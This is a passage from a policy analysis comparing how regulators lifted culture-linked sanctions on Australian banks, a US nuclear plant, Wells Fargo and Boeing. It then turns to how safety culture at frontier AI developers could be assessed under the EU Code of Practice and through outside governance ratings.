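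Because the diagnosis came first, Commonwealth Bank could start its repairs quickly. APRA approved its plan on 29 June 2018, less than two months later, whereas ANZ took seven months to get from undertaking to approved plan. The disadvantage is that Commonwealth Bank carried no capital add-on during the eight-month inquiry. For a bank, a well-founded plan is worth that delay, but a regulator facing an immediate danger might have to impose a temporary restriction first and investigate afterwards.

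Promontory reviewed the plan's progress every quarter. In November 2020 APRA halved the add-on to recognise the bank's work so far. By 30 September 2021 Promontory had assessed every milestone as complete and effective, and every recommendation of the inquiry as closed. But the undertaking and the other A$500 million stayed in place while Commonwealth Bank demonstrated that the changes would last, as the bank explained at the time.

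During this transition period, the bank monitored 15 areas, such as risk culture, board governance and how it dealt with known issues. Promontory ended its reviews in July 2022. APRA removed the rest of the add-on on 30 September, after doing its own work to validate that the repairs were "sustainable and well-embedded" (APRA, 2022).

So the bank carried half the burden for a full year after finishing every task on the list. This is the best protection against milestone counting in any of the three cases, because a committee that exists only to satisfy the regulator has time to stop meeting. It also let APRA see whether the changes lasted once there was no deadline ahead. The weak point is the first release, when APRA halved the burden while the bank was still working through its plan. APRA thus gave up half its pressure before the part of a cultural repair that is hardest to do and to verify.

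A year is also short, since the inquiry blamed a complacency that had grown over years of success. The bank has remained very profitable, so the same pressure towards complacency remains. Once APRA had released the last of the add-on, it had no obvious way to make the bank act if standards slipped, other than starting the process again.

Commonwealth Bank has since paid for two further checks, an interim one that began in September 2024 and a final one at the end of 2025. The final one, Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026), concluded that the bank had sustained its gains in all 15 areas and found no evidence that the complacency, reactiveness, insularity and excessive collegiality of 2018 had returned.

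Promontory also wrote that outcomes for customers will decide whether the repair has succeeded, but its published summary contains no complaint numbers, refund times or error rates. The summary cites leaders' communications and improvements to complaint handling as signs that the bank still thinks about customers. It also reports that staff still give priority to asking "Should we?", a question the inquiry had wanted them to ask about every decision affecting customers. It doesn't mention a product or fee that the bank gave up because the answer was no. A few such decisions would be better evidence than continued use of the question.

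### Westpac: a self-assessment that found too little

In July 2019 Westpac published its self-assessment, a 131-page report by a team of employees and Oliver Wyman consultants. The team concluded that the bank's governance, accountability and culture settings "generally" supported sound management, Broker Daily reported. APRA was evidently more worried than the team, because it imposed an add-on of A$500 million the same month. It added another A$500 million in December, shortly after AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, sued the bank over millions of breaches of money-laundering law.

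APRA investigated Westpac in 2020 and found weaknesses in its culture, governance and accountability. In December that year the bank gave an undertaking to fix them and their root causes, and appointed an independent reviewer. Its repair programme ran for several years. In July 2024 APRA removed A$500 million of the add-on because the bank had made progress, but said the rest would stay until Westpac had completed its transition work and APRA had done further validation. APRA later confirmed that the bank had met its obligations, and it removed the last A$500 million.

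When it did so, APRA cautioned that a successful repair programme may continue to turn up problems from the past. This makes the aftermath hard to judge. If Westpac reports an old overcharging error next year, its new controls may have caught what the old ones missed, or they may have missed it for years. Knowing when the error started and who found it would help tell the two apart. An error that began after the repair and was discovered by a customer or journalist would reflect badly on both the bank and its regulator.

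### What ANZ lacked

ANZ and Westpac received their first add-ons in the same year and for the same amount, but their paths soon diverged:

| | Commonwealth Bank | Westpac | ANZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First add-on | A$1 billion, May 2018 | A$500 million, July 2019 | A$500 million, 2019 |
| Increases | None | To A$1 billion, December 2019 | To A$750 million in 2024, and A$1 billion in April 2025 |
| Undertaking | At the same time as the add-on | December 2020 | April 2025 |
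| First half released | November 2020 | July 2024 | Not yet |
| Rest released | September 2022 | After the transition work and APRA's validation | Not yet |

Commonwealth Bank waited 30 months between its undertaking and its first release, and Westpac waited 43. At that pace ANZ would get its first release between late 2027 and late 2028, eight or nine years after its first add-on.

The most obvious difference is that for almost six years ANZ had to hold extra capital under an add-on but had given no undertaking, so it had made no enforceable promise to reach particular target states. Gonski (2019) told shareholders that the add-on was a contingency against the risk that the self-assessments had raised. A bank can go on holding capital against a risk indefinitely. APRA continued its reviews and discussions, but it didn't raise the add-on until 2024, after concerns emerged about employee conduct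 in the division that trades bonds and other financial products.

Another possible explanation is that ANZ was harder to fix, because its divisions had long adapted central policies to their own practices. Promontory describes this as designing centrally but diluting locally, and ANZ now tells its staff to "adopt, don't adapt". The add-on may also have been too small. Until 2024 ANZ's was only half the size of the other two banks' at their peak, and even the full amount hasn't hurt ANZ much. ANZ made a cash profit of A$7.6 billion in the year to September 2026, according to ShareChat's *ANZ* (2026), and the rating agency Morningstar DBRS (2026) called the add-on's financial impact manageable.

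Commonwealth Bank and Westpac had also each faced a public scandal and an AUSTRAC lawsuit, which probably frightened their boards more than the capital add-ons did. ANZ's scandal came later. APRA then raised ANZ's add-on and accepted an undertaking from the bank at the same time, so if ANZ now improves, nobody will be able to tell which of the two made the difference.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation. ANZ was the only major bank that had not published its self-assessment by July 2019 (Hastie, *ANZ stands alone among the big four*, 2019), and its spokesperson said the decision was up to APRA. Banking Day's *'Reactive' ANZ maintains the secrecy* was still calling for publication in April 2025. If outsiders had been able to read the self-assessment, they could have asked every year what had become of its findings. But Westpac did publish its self-assessment, which was too favourable.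 Neither case supports letting a firm diagnose itself, since ANZ apparently got much of the diagnosis right but failed to act on it, and Westpac missed a good part of it.

With only three banks, all of which got into trouble, no single explanation can be proved. The undertaking is the most plausible one because it supplied what APRA said ANZ had lacked: an outside investigation of root causes and a plan based on it. A regulator could help prevent delay in the first stage by stating from the start that the burden will rise unless it has approved an adequate plan within, say, 12 months.

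### What customers and other regulators saw

Most of the evidence that Commonwealth Bank and Westpac improved comes from the banks, their reviewers and APRA, all of whom helped fix the problems. Other regulators had no stake in that work, so their cases are a useful check on that evidence.

ANZ's misconduct supports APRA's low opinion of the bank. In September 2025, ANZ agreed with ASIC to pay penalties of A$240 million and admitted misconduct that affected both the government and ordinary customers. It had misreported its bond trading, failed to respond to hundreds of customers who said they couldn't keep up with their loans, and not refunded fees charged to thousands of dead customers. Much of this happened while ANZ was subject to APRA's capital add-on. The misconduct also fits McKinsey's description of a reactive bank, where no division takes responsibility for some problems.

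The other two banks have also faced regulatory action. In 2023 ASIC sued Westpac, alleging that it had failed to respond in time to more than 200 customers in financial hardship between 2015 and 2022. ANZ had admitted the same kind of failure, and some of the alleged failures at Westpac occurred while it was carrying out its undertaking. Australia's communications regulator penalised Commonwealth Bank in 2023 for marketing emails that broke the spam rules, and again in 2024 for more than 170 million messages. The bank had begun sending these in November 2022, only weeks after APRA lifted the last of the add-on.

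Commonwealth Bank broke the same law twice, which matters because the inquiry had criticised it for failing to learn from its mistakes. Unwanted emails do far less harm than laundered money, though, and a bank with millions of customers will break some rule every year. Promontory's summary of January 2026 found no evidence of the old failing, but it mentions neither penalty. There may be a good reason, for example that the cause was a technical misunderstanding about which messages counted as marketing, but discussing the penalties would have made the summary more convincing to a sceptic.

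Like counts of near-miss reports, counts of cases can't settle whether the repairs worked, because regulators bring cases years after the events and choose which ones to bring. A fairer test would compare all the large banks over about ten years on a few measures, such as how long they take to refund customers after finding an error and what share of errors they find before anyone complains. If Commonwealth Bank improved more than banks that never gave an undertaking, that would be good evidence that the sanction worked. APRA and ASIC could collect the figures between them.

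### Who pays the reviewer

Promontory, which IBM owns, reviewed Commonwealth Bank's repair work from 2018 to 2022 and carried out both of the later checks. It now reviews ANZ and ASX. Each firm under review appoints and pays Promontory. Representatives of ANZ and Commonwealth Bank also read its draft reports, officially to check for factual errors.

Because Promontory has been appointed repeatedly, it can tell ANZ which problems usually appear at this stage of a large repair, which a newcomer could not. But a reviewer that depends on a handful of large firms for its work has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. If its method misses certain problems, every release that relies on that method will be open to the same error. And when Promontory returned to Commonwealth Bank in 2025, it was in effect checking its own earlier conclusion that the repair was complete and effective, so finding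 that the gains had disappeared would have cast doubt on its own work.

ANZ is an awkward test of how well this works. The bank hired Promontory in 2022, after APRA identified deficiencies in how it managed non-financial risk. Promontory was critical at first and told ANZ to overhaul its programme. According to Capital Brief, it later reported positively on the bank's progress, during the period of the bond-trading scandal. APRA then decided that the programme wouldn't be enough, and ANZ chose Promontory again to review the replacement programme.

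This doesn't prove that Promontory was too lenient, because a reviewer can accurately report that a bank is making good progress on an inadequate plan. If that happened, the fault lay mainly in the question Promontory was asked. Under the 2025 undertaking, Promontory first had to judge the plan itself, and it must now report on target states as well as tasks. These requirements reduce the risk of repeating the mistake, but it would have been better still if someone other than Promontory had judged the plan.

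Promontory has been in more serious trouble elsewhere. In August 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services published an investigation of the firm's work for Standard Chartered, a British bank that had handled payments in breach of US sanctions. The department concluded that Promontory had lacked independent judgement. The firm had toned down its reports and left out wording likely to alarm regulators, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers. Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and to take on no new work of certain kinds in New York for six months. It also accepted that it had not met the department's then-current standards for consultants. This happened more than ten years ago, before IBM bought the firm, and involved a different team in a different country. But it shows the risk in giving a bank the right to read a draft. Outsiders can't tell whether a change corrected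 a fact or softened a conclusion. A regulator can remove most of this risk by requiring the reviewer to send it every draft when the bank receives it, as well as the bank's comments.

An assessor can also fail even if it never alters its report at the client's request. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that became final in 2012, Facebook had to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accountancy firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of its users. In 2019 the Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, which gave it the power to approve the assessor. The assessor must now do independent sampling and testing and may not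 rely primarily on what management says.

By that standard, Promontory's 2026 review of Commonwealth Bank looks limited. Promontory relied on the bank to supply complete and accurate information, met its representatives over several weeks and sat in on several committee meetings. That isn't enough to confirm, years later, that a sanction achieved its purpose, though it may be enough for a bank that wants advice. No undertaking was in force by then, so APRA had no formal say over what Promontory examined.

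The arrangements at ANZ are stronger. APRA approves both the scope of the review and the form of the reports, and ANZ's *Our commitment to uplifting non-financial risk* makes the reports public. Readers can see that Promontory criticised the outcome measures, and can check in later reports whether ANZ improved them. Publication also puts the reviewer's reputation at risk, because people will remember a favourable report if another scandal follows. But a reviewer that knows investors and journalists will read its report may give its harshest criticism by phone instead.

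The most important safeguard is that APRA does not have to accept the reviewer's findings. It did its own validation before removing the last of the add-on at Commonwealth Bank and at Westpac, and at ANZ it rejected a programme on which the reviewer had reported favourably. But when it released the two banks, it said only that it was satisfied, not what it had tested, how many cases it had looked at or what it had found wrong. Some of this would be confidential, but APRA could publish a page describing the tests and the failure rates without identifying any customer or employee. Without such a page, outsiders who doubt the paid reviewer have to trust APRA, which also has an interest in announcing that its sanction worked.

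## Limits on growth and operation: a nuclear plant, Wells Fargo and Boeing

A bank with a capital add-on can keep growing as long as it finds the extra capital. Under a cap on growth or output, a firm may not expand, or in the harshest version may not operate at all, until the regulator is satisfied. US regulators have imposed such limits on a nuclear plant, Wells Fargo and Boeing. All three had a specific failure to fix as well as weaknesses in how they were run. The nuclear regulator went furthest in examining culture before it lifted the limit.

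### Davis-Besse: a reactor that could not restart

In 2001 cracks turned up in the nozzles on top of two reactors at the Oconee nuclear plant, and the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to report on their own nozzles. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, shut it down for refuelling on 16 February 2002 and then inspected the nozzles. After the inspection, employees discovered a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through small cracks for a long time and corroded the metal. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004) traces the damage to FENOC's failure to carry out its own programmes for controlling such corrosion and correcting known problems.

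On 13 March the NRC sent FENOC a letter recording the company's agreement not to restart the reactor without NRC approval. The plant was already off, so the NRC didn't have to order a shutdown, which would probably have required it to show that the plant was dangerous. Instead, FENOC had to show that the plant was fit to run.

The exit conditions began with commitments such as preserving damaged parts as evidence, finding the root cause and checking the rest of the cooling system. In August 2002 an NRC oversight panel added a Restart Checklist, which also covered "organizational effectiveness and human performance". The panel revised the checklist three times over the following year. FENOC didn't know all its exit conditions at the start, but the NRC could hardly have listed problems its inspectors hadn't found yet.

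In its own analysis, FENOC blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that regulations required, which led the plant to accept damaged equipment. The NRC found this analysis too narrow because it might have missed causes in engineering and corporate support. It was not satisfied until July 2003, after FENOC had added further studies. As part of its restart plan, the plant also commissioned an outside study of its culture, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003).

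On 23 November 2003 FENOC told the NRC that, apart from a few well-defined jobs, its plant, programmes and people were ready for restart. In December NRC inspectors found deficiencies that FENOC's assessments had missed, and other faults in equipment and operation became apparent. These problems delayed the planned restart meeting. The NRC wrote that, over the whole shutdown, its inspectors had found problems the company originally missed, "most notably in safety culture", in the correction of known problems and in engineering calculations.

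The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, 15 weeks after FENOC declared itself ready. FENOC may have been sincere in November, since managers who have spent almost two years repairing a plant can easily miss what is still wrong with it. If FENOC had certified its own repairs, the reactor could have restarted with those deficiencies. The other two cases offer no better evidence that an outside check is worthwhile.

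The NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) lists 14 groups of special inspections, including several rounds on management and human performance. The oversight panel stayed in place after the restart, with an extra inspector at the plant. Because FENOC was weak at assessing itself, the NRC changed the plant's licence to require yearly assessments by outside organisations for five years, covering operations, engineering, the correction of problems and safety culture. FENOC hired the assessors, but it had to name them to the NRC 90 days in advance and hand over all their results within 45 days of completion.

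From 2004 to 2009 the NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and checked the assessors' credentials, according to NEI Magazine. These reviews went on for much longer than the year for which APRA kept half of Commonwealth Bank's add-on after the last task. They also burdened the plant much less than the shutdown, when it sold no electricity for two years and FENOC had to replace the damaged head with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan.

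The NRC was partly responsible for the failure. EHS Today reports that an NRC task force found the damage preventable and criticised the agency for not using information it already had. A regulator that missed a problem once may miss it again when it inspects the repair, which is another reason to involve outsiders.

### Wells Fargo: a ceiling on assets

The Federal Reserve (2018) announced its cap on Wells Fargo on 2 February 2018, after "widespread consumer abuses" and other compliance breakdowns. In the best-known abuse, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts customers had not asked for. According to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018), the bank had pursued sales and growth without making sure its risk management was adequate for its size.

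The cap limited the bank's total assets, mostly loans and securities, to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion according to Particle.news' *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*. It applied to the average of the current and previous quarters, which gave the bank some room for temporary swings. If assets reached $1.97 trillion in one quarter, they had to fall to $1.93 trillion or less in the next.

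The bank had to take four steps to get rid of the cap:

1. Within 60 days, submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its management of compliance and operational risk.
2. Get the Federal Reserve to accept the plans in writing.
3. Put the plans into effect and complete an independent review to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.
4. Receive written notice that it had met all the conditions.

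The reviewers had to be outside experts, and the Federal Reserve had to accept both them and the scope of their work. The bank couldn't change an approved plan without written consent. This is stricter than ANZ's arrangement, under which ANZ's board approves the larger changes and APRA hears about them afterwards.

The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the review, and BSS reported that the chief executive, Tim Sloan, was "very confident" that the bank would meet the requirements. The cap lasted until 3 June 2025, when Charlie Scharf was running the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) reports that the Fed had reviewed the outside assessments and completed its own assessment of governance and risk management. It gives no test results, so outsiders cannot check the Fed's conclusion, just as they could not check APRA's.

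The order also required a second independent review, to assess whether the improvements worked and would last. This review had to be completed before the order could end, but not before the Fed lifted the cap. The Fed could therefore remove the heaviest restriction before the review that mattered most for a change of culture, although after seven years it presumably had a good idea of how well the improvements were lasting. It ended the rest of the order the following March, after both reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited the repair to management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue (regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025)).

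The cap mattered to the bank. Its shares surged on news that the cap had been lifted, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), and the bank promised each of its 215,000 full-time employees a $2,000 award, or about $430 million in total. But the Fed had also applied other pressure. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Fed publicly reprimanded the former chief executive and a former lead director, and announced that the bank would replace four board members, a step the order did not require. Wells Fargo had also once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the cap.

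### Boeing: a ceiling on aircraft

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators determined that several bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft (American Machinist). The FAA (2024) grounded 171 aircraft of the same model within hours. On 24 January it told Boeing that it would not approve any increase in MAX production or any new production lines until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality control problems. This limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

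In May 2024 Boeing presented an improvement plan. In *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, FAA head Whitaker told the company to carry out the plan and "transform their safety culture". But he named no specific measures or date for lifting the production cap, according to AviationPros' *FAA Keeps Cap on Boeing 737 Max Production as Safety Concerns Persist*. The FAA instead reviewed performance figures with Boeing every week and its overall progress every month.

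The plan covered staff training, supervision of suppliers, an anonymous reporting system and doing production work in the right order. A regulator could measure whether work is done in order by counting the jobs still unfinished when an aircraft moves to the next stage of the line. Such counts are precise, but without published thresholds neither Boeing nor anyone else could tell which results would be acceptable. The lack of thresholds let the FAA respond to new problems, but it also let the agency relax its demands.

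The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines (Fortune (2025)). In May 2026 Boeing passed what it called a "capstone review" for 47 a month. It had tried out that rate before the review began, and the FAA said it supported the increase (AviationPros). In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the performance indicators "very positive" but gave no figures.

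Accounts differ on whether a numerical cap still exists. AirInsight (2026) reports that the FAA lifted it in March 2026 and now bases its oversight on performance. But the FAA's agreement still matters in practice. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that by late November the agency had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's Everett factory, but that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line there and speed up production.

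The highest rate the FAA had publicly supported by then was 47 a month. Boeing had said in May that it expected to reach that rate within a few months. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that the company is aiming for 52 a month in 2027. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in July the FAA had also restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

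An expert panel had meanwhile examined Boeing's safety culture. Congress ordered the study in 2020, and the FAA convened the 24-member panel in early 2023, a year before the blowout. The panel read some 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews (AirInsight). Its February 2024 report found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. The report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and described how Boeing had put its safety culture into practice as "inadequate and confusing" (Aviation News).

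The panel did most of its work before the accident, so hindsight can't explain its findings, though it might explain those of the Snorre Alpha investigations. The panel's review is therefore one of the better examples of a culture assessment that found trouble in advance. But it is a single case, and the panel studied how Boeing certifies its own designs and aircraft, not whether workers reinstalled bolts.

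In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one. But it did not publicly make any of them a condition for raising the cap, so Boeing could in principle have reached 47 aircraft a month without narrowing the "disconnect".

### What the regulators verified

| | Davis-Besse | Wells Fargo | Boeing |
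|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No restart without approval | Assets no higher than at the end of 2017 | 38 MAX aircraft a month and no new lines |
| Duration | Two years | Seven years and four months | 21 months at 38, then raised in steps |
| Exit conditions | A checklist, revised three times | Four steps set out in the order | Quality control that satisfies the FAA |
| Who checked | NRC inspectors and oversight panel | Outside experts and the Federal Reserve | FAA inspectors |
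| How culture came in | NRC inspections before restart, outside assessments afterwards | Indirectly, through governance, pay and risk controls | An expert panel, with no stated link to the cap |

The Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to align pay and other incentives with risk management, and to impose consequences on people who broke the rules. The order doesn't use the word "culture", but these measures influence it, and a reviewer can check them in personnel records. The FAA mainly checked Boeing's production lines, where good work is a sign of good habits. Each regulator chose something easier to prove than culture, which probably made its decision easier to defend.

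The cap itself makes these signs less reliable, because it eases the competition between safety and output. Workers who build 38 aircraft a month have more time to do each job properly than workers who build 47, so good figures at 38 don't show that quality will hold at the higher rate. Wells Fargo had got into trouble while chasing growth, and because of its cap, nobody could observe for seven years how its managers would behave when free to chase it again.

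The regulators partly solved this problem. Boeing's trial at 47 planes a month put its processes under more pressure before the FAA agreed to the increase, and raising the limit in small steps repeats that test at each level. The NRC's inspectors watched the Davis-Besse restart continuously. A regulator could combine these methods by allowing a short trial at the next level, observing it, and restoring the old limit while it studies the results. Restoring the limit is important because the regulator would find it much harder to withdraw permission once the firm had hired people and signed contracts for the higher level.

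### Structure first, culture later?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, known for his studies of industrial disasters, is associated with the argument that regulators should demand structures, such as reporting lines, powers for safety staff and rules for bonuses, and let culture follow. On this view, people's habits depend largely on who their boss is and what they get paid for, so posters about speaking up will achieve little if the head of safety reports to the factory manager.

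Schein's account of how assumptions form gives this argument some support, since a new structure can change which practices work and, in time, what people take for granted. The argument also has practical appeal because a regulator can order a firm to create a reporting line, and both can see whether it exists.

The Wells Fargo order comes close to this approach. It called for compliance and operational risk staff who are independent of the business they oversee and report separately to the chief risk officer and the board. The US Department of Transportation similarly relied on Boeing's safety management system, a structured process for identifying hazards and managing risk. It called the system a foundation of safe manufacturing and expected it to be a key factor in improving Boeing's safety culture.

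The Davis-Besse nuclear plant and Boeing both had relevant safety structures and still failed. Davis-Besse had a programme for controlling boric acid and another for correcting problems, but carried out neither properly. Boeing had channels for reporting safety concerns, but employees questioned those channels in interviews with the expert panel.

A defender of the argument can reply that these structures were wrong or incomplete, and one of the panel's findings fits this reply well. Some Boeing employees carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) concluded that the reorganisation was an improvement but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed.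 An employee with a new manager may stay silent if the old one can still influence their pay.

The reply can be taken too far, though. If every failure is treated as proof that some further structure was missing, no evidence could count against the argument. At Davis-Besse, FENOC's own analysis pointed to a production focus that managers had established, and it isn't clear which additional structure would have stopped them.

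Hopkins's argument is more convincing about what a regulator should order than about what it should check. A regulator can't order people to hold different assumptions, so it has to start with structures. Before lifting a limit, it should check that people use those structures even when doing so is expensive. For the Boeing employees, it could compare the pay rises of those who had refused to approve an aircraft with those of colleagues who had not. If those who refused did as well over several years, the protection probably works. If nobody had refused, the regulator should find out why.

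### Why a cap can hurt more than a capital charge

The cost of a capital add-on stays roughly the same from year to year, but the cost of a growth cap rises for as long as the firm would otherwise have grown. Suppose Wells Fargo would have grown by 3% a year from $1.95 trillion, and each extra $100 of assets would have earned $1 a year in profit:

| Year under the cap | Assets the bank has missed out on | Profit missed that year |
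|---|---|---|
| 1 | $59 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 3 | $181 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 7 | $448 billion | $4.5 billion |

The growth and profit rates are invented, and the missed profit overstates the harm to shareholders because they would have had to fund part of the growth. If the extra business had earned no more than they could have earned by investing elsewhere, they would have lost nothing. The jump in the share price suggests that investors expected growth to earn more than that, although part of the jump may reflect relief that the Fed considered the bank repaired.

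A cap also affects managers' ambitions more directly, because it stops them from entering markets and winning customers. It constrains fast-growing firms most, including frontier developers. It can also limit the danger while the firm fixes its problems. A reactor that isn't running can't have an accident at full power, and a slower production line gives inspectors more time with each aircraft. An asset cap protects bank customers less, since a bank can mistreat them without growing.

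A limit has little effect if it is higher than the firm can reach. Fortune reports that Boeing's output in 2024 fell well below the cap of 38 planes a month, so for much of that year the cap barely constrained the company. The same cap would be very expensive for Boeing in a boom. A regulator that sets a quantity limit therefore doesn't know how much the sanction will cost the firm, which makes it hard to show that the burden is proportionate.

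### The costs to everyone else

Shareholders bear most of the cost of a capital add-on, whereas a cap also affects customers who did nothing wrong. In 2018 Wells Fargo considered cutting some commercial accounts to make room for retail deposits, though Sloan expected this to affect very few customers. Within a day of the FAA's announcement on Boeing, Southwest Airlines said it expected fewer MAX aircraft that year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. Suppliers also lost expected orders.

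The harm from a cap depends on what alternatives customers have. A company that can't get a loan from Wells Fargo can try another bank, but an airline that wants a large single-aisle jet has essentially one alternative to Boeing: Airbus, which was already ahead in that market. By May 2026 new customers for a 737 MAX faced a wait into the 2030s (AviationPros). A cap on one of two dominant producers strengthens the other, even if that one is no safer, and may lead airlines to keep older aircraft in service longer.

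Regulators can design the limit to reduce this harm. The Wells Fargo cap stopped the bank from growing but let it keep its existing business, which is much easier on customers than a shutdown. A regulator could also exempt services that are hard to replace, such as small-business loans in towns with only one bank. But each exemption lets the firm grow in that area and gives it a strong incentive to reclassify other business as exempt.

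The more customers a firm has, the more people will press the regulator to give way. In May 2026, the FAA supported a production rate of 47 aircraft a month. That same month, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft during President Trump's visit to Beijing. The deal may not have influenced the FAA's inspectors. But if they had found that Boeing wasn't ready, the agency would have had to defend the delay without a published standard that Boeing had failed to meet.

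## What can be known about safety culture at an AI developer

A regulator that wanted to limit an AI developer's growth because of its culture would need evidence of what the company does when safety gets in the way of a launch. The EU has described what a healthy risk culture at such a company looks like. Two outside groups have graded the largest developers on related points, mostly from what the companies publish. There is less evidence about behaviour, but some comes from a serious incident in July 2026 and from employees who have spoken out. More may come from four organisations that OpenAI agreed to let inside in November 2026, although the terms of their access make culture hard to study.

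### What developers promise under the EU's code

Companies that build general-purpose AI models can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, signatories whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The code gives seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
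- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
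- The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it.

A nuclear inspector would recognise most of this list, which covers leadership, challenge and an environment for raising concerns. But the indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can choose among them, and it could meet the first and the sixth by sending two emails a year. The survey indicator sets no minimum response rate and doesn't specify who must run the survey, so a company could run it itself, hear from a third of its staff and report that they feel comfortable.

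The last indicator covers only protections for people who go to the authorities or the public. An outside evaluator invited in by the company is neither, so an employee who tells the evaluator about a problem may not be protected.

A supervisor could learn more from three other parts of the code, which can be checked from records without asking staff how they feel. Signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. They must also give their risk staff adequate resources, including computing power. A large company can satisfy the rules on responsibility by, among other things, having a senior executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk.

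### Grades for documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks are the published policies in which developers explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, for one whose treatment of it is exemplary. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

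Three of the criteria concern culture: the tone that leaders set, risk culture in everyday work, and whether staff can speak up. On everyday risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and "embedding risk-aware practices" in its engineers' daily work. Anthropic received 50% for mandatory information security training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also received 50%, for writing that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, though such a survey would not necessarily cover whether they are afraid to raise concerns.

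These scores measure what companies have written, not how they behave. A company whose framework scores 10% because it barely mentions risk culture may still have a good risk culture. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also give an example of a company not doing what its framework says. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 75% if it adopted the best governance provision that any of the 12 companies had written on each point. Google DeepMind, which scored 12% on governance, could therefore raise its score sixfold by copying its competitors' documents, even if its staff did nothing differently.

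Documents are still worth reading, because a regulator can hold a company to a written promise and outsiders can notice when the company withdraws it. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. The next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind may have kept all three councils, but outsiders no longer know which body to ask about those decisions.

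The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. Their governance grade covers company structure and three aspects of whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The last of these comes closest to measuring behaviour. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a questionnaire that four companies didn't answer.

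The two assessments compare as follows for the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leading developers:

| Company | Governance score for its framework (2025) | Governance grade in the index (2026) | Answered the index's questionnaire | One of the index's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | Yes | Restore the credibility of its commitments |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | Yes | Stop leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group |
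| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | Yes | Make clear who can decide to halt a deployment |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | Yes | Strengthen whistleblower protections |
| xAI | 16% | F | No | Build a substantial safety team |

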